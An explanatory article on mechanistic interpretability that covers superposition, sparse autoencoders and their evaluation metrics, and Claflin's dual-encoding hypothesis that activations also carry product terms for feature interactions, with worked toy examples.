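# Superposition and dual encoding of features in neural networks, and joint training as a test

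## Features, activations and sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by working out what the numbers inside it represent. Most current work on language models assumes that a network's internal state is a sum of separate pieces, each standing for one property of the text, and that there are more pieces than the space has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Claflin (2025), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, proposed that the same internal state also carries information that this sum leaves out, about how the concepts in the text combine. He tested this "dual encoding" hypothesis by training a sparse autoencoder, the standard tool for finding the pieces, jointly with a second component that models interactions between the pieces.

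### Activations, features and neurons

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and runs each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the *activation*. This list can be treated as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry. *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023), studied a small model whose activation had 512 entries, one for each neuron in the layer.

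A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French, mentioning a dog, or having a formal tone. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists the lack of a satisfying formal definition of the term among the most significant open questions in the field. Most researchers share the working assumption that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the activation extends further along that direction when the feature is more strongly present.

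Networks would be easier to interpret if those directions lined up with single neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, describe the ideal case, an image classifier in which one neuron fires only for the colour red and another only for a left-facing curve. Real neurons sometimes come close to this, but often they don't. Bricken and colleagues found one in their model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An older image model, Inception v1, has a neuron that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*. A LessWrong post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, reports that GPT-4 could write a short explanation that captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI language model. That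 is under 2 percent, though some of the failures may be due to GPT-4's explanations rather than the neurons.

Neurons can become polysemantic when there are more features than neurons, since some neurons then have to serve several features. It can also happen without this crowding. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that if two features have orthogonal directions, each aligned with one neuron, rotating those directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons polysemantic. The rotation loses no information, and reversing it restores one feature per neuron.

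Bricken and colleagues reach the same result another way. Their example has a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts perfectly when that feature is present and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two of the features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training that minimises this loss therefore favours a neuron that fires for two features. So a polysemantic neuron is weak evidence about how a network arranges its features, and researchers have moved from looking for features in single neurons to looking for them in directions that run across many neurons.

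### A sum, or a sum and something more

Suppose a sentence brings together "surprise" and "birthday". If activations are sums of feature directions, then, leaving out everything else in the sentence, the activation is roughly

$$x \approx b + f_{\text{surprise}}\,d_{\text{surprise}} + f_{\text{birthday}}\,d_{\text{birthday}}$$

where $b$ is a fixed offset, each $f$ is a number for how strongly the feature is present, and each $d$ is that feature's direction. "Surprise" then makes the same kind of contribution whether its companion is "birthday" or "diagnosis". Yet, as Claflin observes, the first pair produces joy and the second anxiety, and a competent language model has to get that difference from somewhere.

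The network might compute the difference in later layers, from a sum that shows only that both concepts are present. Or the activation might already contain the difference, as an extra term that depends on both values and vanishes when either concept is missing. In between, a network could give "happy surprise" its own direction, making the combination one more entry in the sum. Much of the difficulty of the subject is telling these cases apart without a list of the network's features.

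### How a sparse autoencoder works

Older statistical methods, such as principal component analysis, can find at most as many directions as the activation has dimensions. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) has no such limit. It is a second, much smaller network that researchers train on activations collected from the first. Its task is to rebuild each activation from a few active units out of a very large set. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the basic version like this:

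$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The first equation is the encoder. It subtracts a learned offset from the activation $x$, then gives each unit a score equal to a weighted sum of the shifted entries plus a bias. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, replaces every negative score with zero. The result $z$ is the *code*, a list with one value per unit, most of them zero.

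The second equation is the decoder. Each unit has a fixed vector, its *decoder direction*, which is one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The decoder multiplies each direction by its unit's value, sums the results and adds back the offset to produce the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. An SAE can therefore describe an activation only as a sum of directions, whatever the activation contains.

An SAE's units are candidates for the network's features, but whether a given unit matches a feature has to be established. The literature sometimes calls the units features, though Sharkey and colleagues note that many researchers call them "latents" to distinguish them from the network's features.

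Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first part of the loss is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty, equal to $\lambda$ times the sum of the sizes of the unit values, that pushes most of those values to zero. The penalty also often makes the active values a little too small, because shrinking them all slightly is the easiest way to reduce it.

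For that reason Gao and colleagues drop the penalty and use a rule named *TopK*, which keeps the K largest unit values and sets the rest to zero. The researcher can then choose the number of active units directly, and the loss is just the squared distance. The drawback is that whether a unit stays active depends on how large the others are. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) trained a TopK SAE with K = 64 on a version of GPT-4o, and after training replaced TopK with a rule under which each unit's value doesn't depend on the others.

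These dictionaries of units can be large. Claflin's has 50,000 units for one middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, an open language model, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million units on GPT-4. The number of units in use can be smaller than the total, because some may stop firing altogether during training. Gao and colleagues saw this happen to up to 90 percent of units without countermeasures, and to 7 percent of the units in their largest SAE with countermeasures.

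In a toy example of these steps with invented numbers, the activation is the two-dimensional vector (2, 1), and the SAE has three units, labelled "surprise", "birthday" and "formal tone". Each unit's encoder weights equal its decoder direction, and $b_{\text{pre}}$ is zero.

| Unit | Decoder direction | Weighted sum | ReLU version, with a bias of −0.2 | TopK version, K = 1, no bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
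| surprise | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| birthday | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| formal tone | (−0.6, −0.8) | −2.0 | 0 | 0 |

The ReLU version reconstructs the activation as 1.8 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1) = (1.8, 0.8). Each coordinate is off by 0.2, so the squared distance is 0.08. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, the penalty adds 0.1 × 2.6 = 0.26, for a total loss of 0.34. The TopK version keeps only one unit active, so it returns (2, 0), and the squared distance is 1.

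A second activation, (−1.2, −1.6), comes from a formal text with no surprises or birthdays in it. The weighted sums are −1.2, −1.6 and 2.0, so TopK keeps "formal tone", and the reconstruction, 2 × (−0.6, −0.8), equals the activation exactly. Three units can therefore represent activations in a two-dimensional space, at least on inputs where only the third is active.

### Measuring what the reconstruction misses

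The *SAE error* is the activation minus its reconstruction, $x - \hat{x}$. In the toy case, the error on the first activation is (0.2, 0.2) for the ReLU version and (0, 1) for TopK. The TopK error is the whole of "birthday", which the SAE has a unit for but left out because K was too small. An error can thus come from the limits of the SAE as well as from something its units cannot express.

To judge an SAE over many activations, researchers compare its errors with those of a lazy rival that returns the average activation every time. *Aligned Training* (2026), a paper on improving SAEs, gives the usual formula for *variance explained*:

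$$1 - \frac{\text{mean of } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\text{mean of } \lVert x - \mu \rVert^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation. A perfect SAE scores 1, and one that does no better than the average scores 0. The two toy activations each lie at a squared distance of 4.25 from their average, and the TopK version's mean squared error is 0.5, so it explains 1 − 0.5/4.25, or about 88 percent, of the variance. Claflin reports 86.4 percent for his 50,000-unit SAE, along with a reconstruction loss of 0.136. The two figures sum to one, which suggests that his loss is simply the unexplained fraction.

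A high score for variance explained doesn't guarantee that an SAE is informative. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs, that an infinitely wide SAE could give every activation its own unit and reconstruct everything perfectly, but we would learn nothing from it. Variance explained also weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, and a direction can vary a lot with little effect on the model's output.

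The *substitution test* measures that effect. Researchers run the model on some text, replace the activation at the chosen layer with its reconstruction, and let the remaining layers run as usual. The model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and researchers check how much the substitution changes those probabilities. There are two standard measures of the change.

*Cross-entropy loss* is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If substitution raises it, the model has become worse at predicting text. *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* ignores which token came next and compares the whole distribution before substitution, *P*, with the one after, *Q*:

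$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{t} P(t)\,\ln \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions give every token the same probability and positive otherwise. It can be positive even when the cross-entropy loss does not change. Suppose (invented numbers again) that after "a surprise birthday" the original model gives "party" a probability of 0.5, "cake" 0.3 and "visit" 0.2, and that substitution swaps the probabilities of "cake" and "visit". If the text continues with "party", the cross-entropy loss stays at ln 2, about 0.69, but the KL divergence is about 0.04.

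Raw values of either measure are hard to interpret, so many papers rescale the cross-entropy loss into a score called *loss recovered*. A score of 0 corresponds to the loss when researchers replace the activation with zeros, and 1 to the loss of the unmodified model. Gao and colleagues object that zeroing out a layer raises the loss so much that even a poor SAE scores well. Their own 16-million-unit SAE scores 98.2 percent, yet GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place has the loss of a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's training compute.

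### Reading and editing models

Researchers want to use these decompositions to monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning and to change their internal mechanisms, which Sharkey and colleagues list among the field's main goals. In a small-scale example of an edit, Bricken and colleagues found a unit that is active almost only on Arabic script and held it at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers. The continuation shifted towards Arabic script. Setting a unit to a chosen value like this is known as *clamping*. If activations are sums of feature directions, then a good enough list of active units fully describes the activation, and clamping one unit changes only one known component. (The effect on the output can still depend on context, because the later layers are not linear.) If activations also hold information about combinations of features, a monitor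 that checks "surprise" and "birthday" one at a time will miss the information about the pair. An edit to "surprise" alone would leave that information in place, and the later layers would still compute with it.

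## The additive view: overlapping directions and interference

Defenders of the additive view deny that an activation holds anything beyond the sum of its feature directions. Suppose the network represents $d$ features with values $f_1, \dots, f_d$, and each has a direction $w_i$ in a space of $m$ dimensions. Leaving out the fixed offset, the activation is

$$h = Wf = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i\,w_i$$

where $W$ is the matrix that has the directions as its columns. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions. If there are more features than that, some directions overlap, and anything that measures the activation along one of them also picks up a little of the others.

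Elhage and colleagues give several reasons to expect sums. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is linear. A neuron fires more strongly the better its input matches its weights, so its output is already a feature value along a direction. A neuron in the next layer can then pick out that feature in one step, which it couldn't do if the feature were stored nonlinearly. They also point to word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen".

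The view doesn't specify how the network computes the feature values from the text. Elhage and colleagues think the features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, and only the step from feature values to activation has to be linear.

Overlap by itself is easy to come by, since any large set of vectors in a small space will overlap. The definition that Shi and colleagues adopt from Prieto and colleagues (2026) therefore has two conditions. A set of features is in superposition if

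1. each feature's direction has a nonzero inner product with the direction of at least one other feature in the set, and
2. a single readout recovers the value of every feature in the set with $R^2 \ge 1 - \varepsilon$, for a stated tolerance $\varepsilon$.

Here $R^2$ is the variance explained, computed for the feature's value instead of the whole activation. A readout is any function from the activation back to the feature values. Shi and colleagues call it a decoder, which is confusing because in an SAE the encoder does this job. The two conditions can hold for a set with fewer features than dimensions, so the survey also counts how many features per dimension a readout can recover. Superposition in the usual sense means this count is above one.

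### Why sparsity makes overlap pay

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training alone would produce such a code. They made up the features so that they would know the right answer. Each feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, and each has an importance $I_i$ that weights its errors in the loss. A small network compresses the features into fewer dimensions, $h = Wf$, and is trained to recover them as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$.

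When the network has five features to store in two dimensions, it stores more of them as they become sparser. If every feature is always active, it gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. If each feature is zero 80 percent of the time, it stores four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon.

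The reason shows up in the loss. Without the ReLU, it behaves like

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1 - \lVert w_i \rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(w_j \cdot w_i)^2$$

The first sum is the loss from leaving features out, and the second is the loss from interference. With two features of importance 1 and only one dimension, dropping one feature gives a total loss of 1. Storing both in opposite directions, as $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -1$, brings the first sum to zero but raises the second to 2. Shortening these vectors can lower the total to 1 at best, the same as dropping a feature. Elhage and colleagues note that, in general, a linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

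With a ReLU, negative interference causes no error as long as only one feature is active at a time. If only the first feature is active, the readout for the second is −1, and the ReLU turns that into the correct answer, zero. Errors remain when features are active together, which happens less often when features are sparser.

Positive interference is harder to remove. In a regular pentagon of unit-length directions, neighbouring directions have an inner product of about 0.31, so a fully active feature produces a false reading of 0.31 on each neighbour. A bias of −0.31 removes the false reading but also cuts the reading of a fully active feature from 1 to 0.69, so training has to balance the two errors.

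Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the basic results, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of them carry over to real networks.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, proved how large the benefit can be in a closely related model. They replaced the ReLU with an odd power, $t^q$, and made all features equally important, each active with probability $p$. They then bounded how much lower the squared error can be with the best possible $W$ than with a readout that always returns zero. With perpendicular directions, or with no nonlinearity, this improvement is of order $pm$, roughly the contribution of $m$ features. With overlapping directions, it can reach order $pm^q$ if there are more than $m^q$ features and $p$ is below about $m^{-q}$. For a cubic readout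 and ten dimensions, that would be the contribution of about 1,000 features instead of 10, ignoring constants that the proof leaves unspecified. The theorem concerns the best possible $W$, which training may not find.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case of superposition stores two features in a single number. Shi and colleagues take two independent features, each 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and store them as $h = f_1 - f_2$. They read out the first feature with $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second with $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$.

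| $f_1, f_2$ | Probability | $h$ | ReLU readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | $(1-p)^2$ | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | $p(1-p)$ | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | $p(1-p)$ | −1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | $p^2$ | 0 | 0, 0 (wrong) |

The readout fails only when both features are active. Each feature's mean squared error is therefore $p^2$, and its variance is $p(1-p)$, so

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is 0.89 for features that are active 10% of the time and 0.99 for features that are active 1% of the time. It approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

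A linear readout does much worse. The best $R^2$ it can reach for $f_1$ is the squared correlation between $f_1$ and $h$. Writing $v$ for the variance of each feature, the covariance of $f_1$ with $h$ is $v$ and the variance of $h$ is $2v$, which gives

$$R^2 = \frac{v^2}{v \cdot 2v} = \frac{1}{2}$$

Half of the variation in $h$ comes from the other feature, and a linear map cannot filter it out. Making the features rarer doesn't help, since the signal and the interference shrink together.

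Yet the encoding is linear, because it is just one number minus another. The need for a nonlinear readout therefore doesn't show that the network encodes anything nonlinearly. Shi and colleagues follow Prieto and colleagues in calling this case "non-linear superposition", which is a misleading name because it suggests that the encoding is nonlinear. For the same reason, a feature may be present even when a linear probe (a linear readout that researchers fit for one named property) does badly.

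The code produces the same activation when both features are active as when neither is, so no readout of any kind can tell these cases apart. If the network's task depended on that distinction, the additive view would predict that training finds a different arrangement.

### How many dimensions the features need

Larger codes depend on the readout in the same way. The results are usually stated as the width a layer must have if at most $k$ of the $d$ features are active on any one input.

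| Readout | Width that suffices | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed linear map | order $k^2 \log d$, at a fixed tolerance | every feature value to within the tolerance, on every input with at most $k$ active features |
| Linear map followed by a ReLU | no general formula | exact in some small arrangements, depending on which features are active together |
| Sparse optimisation | order $k \log(d/k)$ | exact values, if $W$ nearly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors |
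| Any function at all | no general formula | fails wherever two possible inputs produce the same activation |

Shi and colleagues credit the linear result to Garg and colleagues (2026). It comes with a lower bound of order $(k^2/\log k)\log(d/k)$, which holds for any choice of directions and map when $k$ is at most of order $\log d$. Sparse optimisation means searching, separately for each activation, for the sparsest set of feature values that would produce it.

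In both cases $k$ is the number of features active at once, and the total number of features, $d$, enters only through a logarithm. Doubling $k$ roughly quadruples the width needed for a linear map and roughly doubles it for sparse optimisation, while doubling $d$ barely changes either. This is why people say that a layer can hold exponentially many features, but the claim requires $k$ to stay fixed as features are added. Elhage and colleagues note that in their toy model each feature is active with a fixed probability, so $k$ grows with $d$, and the number of features that fit grows only in proportion to the width.

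A basic SAE encodes activations with one linear map followed by a ReLU. Even when an activation is an exact sum of feature directions, the SAE can therefore misidentify features that a slower search would recover.

### Measuring superposition in trained networks

Nobody has a list of a language model's features to check these results against, so the evidence from trained models is indirect. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate the number of features per neuron from an SAE's code. They add up how strongly each unit fires over many inputs, turn the totals into shares $p_i$ that sum to one, and compute

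$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Four units with equal shares give $F = 4$. If one unit accounts for nearly all of the activity, $F$ is close to 1. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition.

On toy models, where the true value is known, the estimate had a correlation of 0.94 with that value. In Pythia-70M, a small open language model, the ratio peaks in the early feed-forward layers and then declines. Networks compressed to run simple algorithms had about one feature per neuron or fewer, probably because their inputs aren't sparse, as the toy model predicts. But the measure assumes that the SAE's units represent the network's features. It can estimate how much superposition there is if activations are sums, but it can't test whether they are sums.

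The way loss changes with model width also provides evidence. If many directions are spread evenly in $m$ dimensions, the squared inner product of two of them averages $1/m$, so the loss due to interference should fall in proportion to $1/m$ as models get wider. Liu and colleagues (2025), whose work Shi and colleagues review, fitted the loss of open language models against width and found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. Shi and colleagues see this as a reason to test the mechanism further, since a matching exponent doesn't establish that interference causes the loss.

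### Why units stay polysemantic

Claflin begins his case against the additive view by noting that many SAE units respond to seemingly unrelated things, even though SAEs reconstruct activations well. This happens across different models and scales. He argues that it shouldn't keep happening if sums captured everything.

The additive view can explain why single neurons are polysemantic, since crowding and rotation can both make them so. Shi and colleagues also describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on networks with spare capacity, where random starting weights can tie several features to the same neuron and a penalty that encourages sparse activity can keep them there.

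Sharing is harder to explain in SAE units, because SAEs are designed to undo it. One possible explanation is interference. An SAE's encoder is simple, so a unit may fire on a feature whose direction merely overlaps with that of the feature it is supposed to detect. The SAE may also have fewer units than the network has features, in which case it has to leave some features out or use one unit for several.

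The remaining explanations concern what SAE training rewards. In *feature splitting*, several SAE units divide up a single feature of the network. An SAE might have one unit for dogs in news stories and another for dogs in children's books, although the network has only a "dog" feature. An SAE with more units has more opportunities to do this, and Shi and colleagues note that an SAE can split features and still score well on standard evaluations.

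In *feature absorption*, a unit for a specific concept takes over part of a more general one. Suppose a network has perpendicular, unit-length directions for "dog" and "poodle", and both features have the value 1 whenever a text mentions a poodle. An SAE with one unit for each reconstructs the activation exactly, and the two unit values add up to 2. Now replace the "poodle" unit's decoder direction with one halfway between the two:

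$$d_{\text{dog}} + d_{\text{poodle}} = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{d_{\text{dog}} + d_{\text{poodle}}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

One unit with the value $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ now replaces two, which lowers the sparsity penalty while keeping the reconstruction exact. A TopK SAE also benefits, because this frees one of its K places. But the "dog" unit no longer activates on poodles, and the "poodle" unit mixes both features, so clamping it also changes "dog". Both problems occur even though the activations are exact sums.

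There is also a theoretical reason not to treat units as features. Shi and colleagues cite an analysis by Cui and colleagues (2025) in which even the best possible SAE recovers the true features only if they are extremely sparse. Polysemantic units would therefore appear even if the additive view were exactly right, so their persistence can't show whether it is. Some of them may still have the cause Claflin proposes.

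### Combinations as features of their own

The additive view accounts for the joy in a birthday surprise by adding a feature. Since a feature can be any nonlinear function of the input, "surprise and birthday together" qualifies, and the activation becomes

$$h = f_{\text{surprise}}\,w_{\text{surprise}} + f_{\text{birthday}}\,w_{\text{birthday}} + f_{\text{both}}\,w_{\text{both}}$$

where $f_{\text{both}}$ is zero unless both concepts are present. This is still a sum of directions, although a product term could describe the same activation.

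A network only needs directions for the pairs of features that are useful to it, not for all of the roughly 1.25 billion pairs that 50,000 features can form. Pairs are also rare, and superposition works best with rare features. Two independent features that are each active one time in a hundred occur together one time in ten thousand.

The network also has to compute the conjunctions. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues (2024) in which each neuron receives input from a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so that it fires only if at least two of them are active. Averaging over the neurons connected to both features in a pair shows whether both are active. If the number of features active at once is fixed, a linear map can read off every pairwise conjunction of $d$ features this way. When the input features are themselves in superposition, the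 network needs a width of order $\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors. Those factors can be enormous at realistic sizes, so the construction shows what is possible in principle but provides little evidence about real models.

It is less certain that training finds such solutions, and the survey describes a dispute about it. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features, and it did better than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the set-up had accidentally mixed a linear component into the target, and that removing it eliminated the advantage. Without that component, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found that a network trained on squared error again handled only half the features. When they trained on the fourth power of the error instead, the network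 spread each feature over five to seven shared neurons. Training can therefore find a shared code for computation, but in this task it depended on the loss function. The dispute also shows the risk of inferring a network's mechanism from an improvement in loss.

The additive view has a weakness when several objects appear at once. If a scene contains a red triangle and a blue square, the features "red", "blue", "triangle" and "square" are all active, and they would be equally active for a blue triangle and a red square. Elhage and colleagues mention this "binding problem" in a footnote but don't address it. Directions for "red triangle" and "blue square" would solve it, but this approach would require one direction for every pairing that matters.

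More generally, a view that can add a feature whenever it needs one may be impossible to refute. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be. They don't want to count every function of the input as a feature, and they exclude mixtures such as "cat plus car", but they have no definition that settles which functions qualify. The additive view is only testable together with some limit on the features it may use, such as their number or complexity.

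### The argument against nonlinear compression

Networks contain nonlinear functions, so they could in principle pack information more tightly than any sum. In an appendix, Elhage and colleagues give an example that stores two numbers $x$ and $y$, both between 0 and 1, in a single number:

$$t = \frac{\lfloor Zx \rfloor + y}{Z}$$

The brackets mean rounding down. With $Z = 10$, $x = 0.57$ and $y = 0.2$, the result is $t = (5 + 0.2)/10 = 0.52$. The first decimal place gives $x$ to within a tenth, and the rest gives $y$ exactly. A network can only approximate the sudden jumps that rounding requires, using steep slopes. Even a crude version with $Z = 3$ had a lower squared error on random values than keeping only one of the numbers or storing their average.

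They still doubt that networks use such schemes widely. Most of a network's computation is linear, so it would have to unpack the numbers before using them, and packing would help only with information that must be stored through many layers before it is used. Gradient descent would also have trouble learning the scheme, because the steep slopes in the packing step have to line up with those in the unpacking step. The scheme also needs extra neurons, and they estimate that the example takes about 36 before it beats linear storage. That comparison is for features that are always active, and sparse features should favour superposition even more.

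These are arguments about what is likely. Elhage and colleagues describe the last point as intuition and list the use of nonlinear representations among their open questions. They also suggest testing this by giving autoencoders several layers on each side of a very narrow bottleneck and seeing what codes they learn.

Claflin objects to the assumption behind this reasoning that features overlap only because many must fit into a small space. He suggests that the overlap may carry information about how features relate. For example, a neuron that responds to both "late" and "party" might be computing something about the pair, such as "fashionable", rather than storing two unrelated features for lack of room.

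If he is right, the argument about the extra computation needed for unpacking is somewhat weaker. Elhage and colleagues were considering schemes that pack unrelated numbers together and must unpack them before use, whereas the next layer could use a signal about "late" and "party" together without unpacking it. But the example doesn't yet favour his reading, because a neuron that responds to "late" alone and to "party" alone is what we would expect from ordinary sharing. Evidence that the neuron computes a relation would have to include a response to the two together that differs from what the separate responses predict. Even then, proponents of the additive view could count the difference as a conjunction feature.

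Elhage and colleagues argue that nonlinear encoding would be a fundamental problem for interpretability if a network carried out complex computations on the encoded information without ever unpacking it. If the network only stored information nonlinearly, researchers could work out the packing and unpacking steps like any other part of the computation. Elhage and colleagues thought complex computation without unpacking was unlikely, but it is close to what Claflin proposes.

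## The dual-encoding view: identity and integration in one space

Claflin hypothesizes that a network keeps two kinds of information in the same activation. *Feature identity* is which concepts are present, such as "Paris", "democracy" or "positive sentiment", and he accepts that current SAEs capture it well. *Feature integration* is how those concepts combine. For a surprise birthday, the activation would hold something about the resulting joy as well as the two concepts, and for a surprise diagnosis, something about the anxiety. Although he calls identity and integration two "spaces", he proposes that the network compresses both into the same dimensions.

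The case for dual encoding is strongest in the middle of a language model. By that point, many nonlinear layers have begun to compute what the concepts mean in combination. Later layers depend on those results, which only the activations can carry. Claflin suggests that the nonlinear relationships learned by earlier layers may matter more than people have thought. Because a layer has limited capacity, he also expects the network to encode both identity and integration in the dimensions it has.

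Claflin's proposal also avoids part of Elhage and colleagues' argument that nonlinear codes take extra computation to unpack. In his scheme, concepts keep their linear directions, so a later layer can still read "birthday" in one step, and only information about combinations is nonlinear. He describes this as a possible middle path.

A defender of the additive view can accept much of this. Joy is a property of the text, so the earlier layers could compute it and give it a direction like any other feature. The birthday example can be explained even without a separate direction for joy. If "birthday" leans towards joy and "diagnosis" towards anxiety, a readout that subtracts one from the other gets both cases right without using "surprise". The example requires an interaction only if "surprise" itself does something different in the two settings. Testing this requires comparing texts that contain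 both "surprise" and a setting concept such as "birthday", each one alone, and neither.

### Overlap as structure

Claflin sees overlap between directions as "computational structure encoding meaningful relationships between concepts", whereas the additive view treats it as interference. He suggests that the neuron for "late" and "party" may be computing "fashionable", and that one for "late" and "meeting" may be computing "problematic". If he is right, an SAE that treats the overlap as interference would discard information that the network uses.

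He argues that this would explain several observations together. Polysemantic neurons appear in many models, certain combinations of features recur, and changing a single feature often has context-dependent effects. Features also emerge abruptly during training, which he interprets as patterns of integration becoming dedicated features.

Each of these observations already has another explanation, although a single one for all of them would be attractive. Crowding and rotation can make neurons polysemantic in any model. Certain features appear together because their concepts appear together in the text. An edit to a purely additive activation can have context-dependent effects because the later layers are nonlinear. Claflin himself mentions that Elhage and colleagues saw such abrupt changes in toy models, where the changes suggest that the network is learning to pack its features efficiently.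 The features in those models are random numbers that the network only has to reproduce, so it has nothing to integrate.

Overlap alone also can't encode how two concepts combine. Once training ends, the overlap between the directions for "late" and "party" is a fixed number, the same for every text. It could reflect that the two concepts are related, much as similar concepts might have similar directions. But when both concepts are present, their directions still add up to an ordinary sum, so the activation needs a further term to represent anything new about the combination.

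### Product terms in the activation

The hypothesis combines three claims: activations contain terms that depend on products of feature values, some features exist mainly to serve combinations, and polysemantic units encode relations between their concepts. Any of these could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

Leaving out the fixed offset, an activation with product terms has the form

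$$x = \sum_i f_i\,w_i + \sum_{i<j} f_i f_j\,u_{ij}$$

The first sum is the additive view. In the second, each pair of features has a vector $u_{ij}$ that enters the activation only when both features are active. This account of integration is narrower than Claflin's definition, on which integration "may include" relationships that linear combinations can't capture. His 2026 conference paper uses linear and nonlinear "integrations" in many places where his 2025 preprint has "interactions". The additive view can also express a linear signal about combinations, so the two views could differ in the product terms.

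An example with invented numbers shows what a product term does. Suppose "surprise" has the direction (1, 0), "birthday" has the direction (0, 1), and the pair has the vector $u$ = (−0.5, 0.5).

| Concepts present | Sum of directions | With the product term |
|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| surprise | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| birthday | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| both | (1, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) |

In the additive column the four points are the corners of a parallelogram, here a square. The product term moves the fourth corner and leaves the others where they were. The size and direction of the move follow from the four activations:

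$$u = x_{\text{both}} - x_{\text{surprise}} - x_{\text{birthday}} + x_{\text{neither}}$$

If the additive view is right and the network has no feature for the pair, this difference is zero. Product terms predict a nonzero difference.

Because both kinds of information share the same dimensions, a single activation can be ambiguous. In the example, (0.5, 1.5) could be a plain sum of half a unit of "surprise" and one and a half units of "birthday", or both features could have the value 1 and interact. Telling these apart requires knowing the feature values from another source, such as texts written to contain each concept to a known degree.

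A nonzero difference still wouldn't refute the additive view, since its defenders can add a feature for the pair. If features are either 0 or 1, the product $f_i f_j$ is the value of a feature for "both present", and $u_{ij}$ is that feature's direction, so the two descriptions give identical activations.

Graded features help distinguish a product from a thresholded sum. A neuron that adds the values of "surprise" and "birthday", subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU matches their product when both values are 1. When both are 0.5, the product is 0.25 but the neuron outputs 0. If the network uses product terms, the effect of "surprise" should grow in proportion to the strength of "birthday". A feature for the pair could show the same pattern, but the additive view gives no reason to expect it.

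Rare pairs might offer another way to compare the dual-encoding and additive views. A network can't learn a separate vector for each of more than a billion pairs, so any workable version of the dual-encoding view has to build $u_{ij}$ from something the network stores for each single feature. The fourth corner should then move even for pairs that hardly ever occurred in training. If the network has features only for useful pairs, as a restricted version of the additive view holds, most unfamiliar pairs should stay at the corner of the parallelogram. This would test only the restricted version, because the random circuit of Hänni and colleagues, which additive theorists use to show how a network could compute conjunctions, also responds to every pair.

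### Interaction is not co-occurrence

Claflin is interested in features that "compute together", and he distinguishes his hypothesis from studies of which features tend to be active together. Such a study might find that "fire" often appears with "hearth" and also with "forest", but it wouldn't show that the first pair suggests warmth and comfort while the second suggests destruction and an emergency.

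The equation separates co-occurrence, which is how often $f_i$ and $f_j$ are both active, from interaction, which is what the activation contains when they are. "Fire" and "hearth" could appear together constantly and still have $u_{ij}$ equal to zero, while a pair that occurs once in a million tokens could have a large $u_{ij}$.

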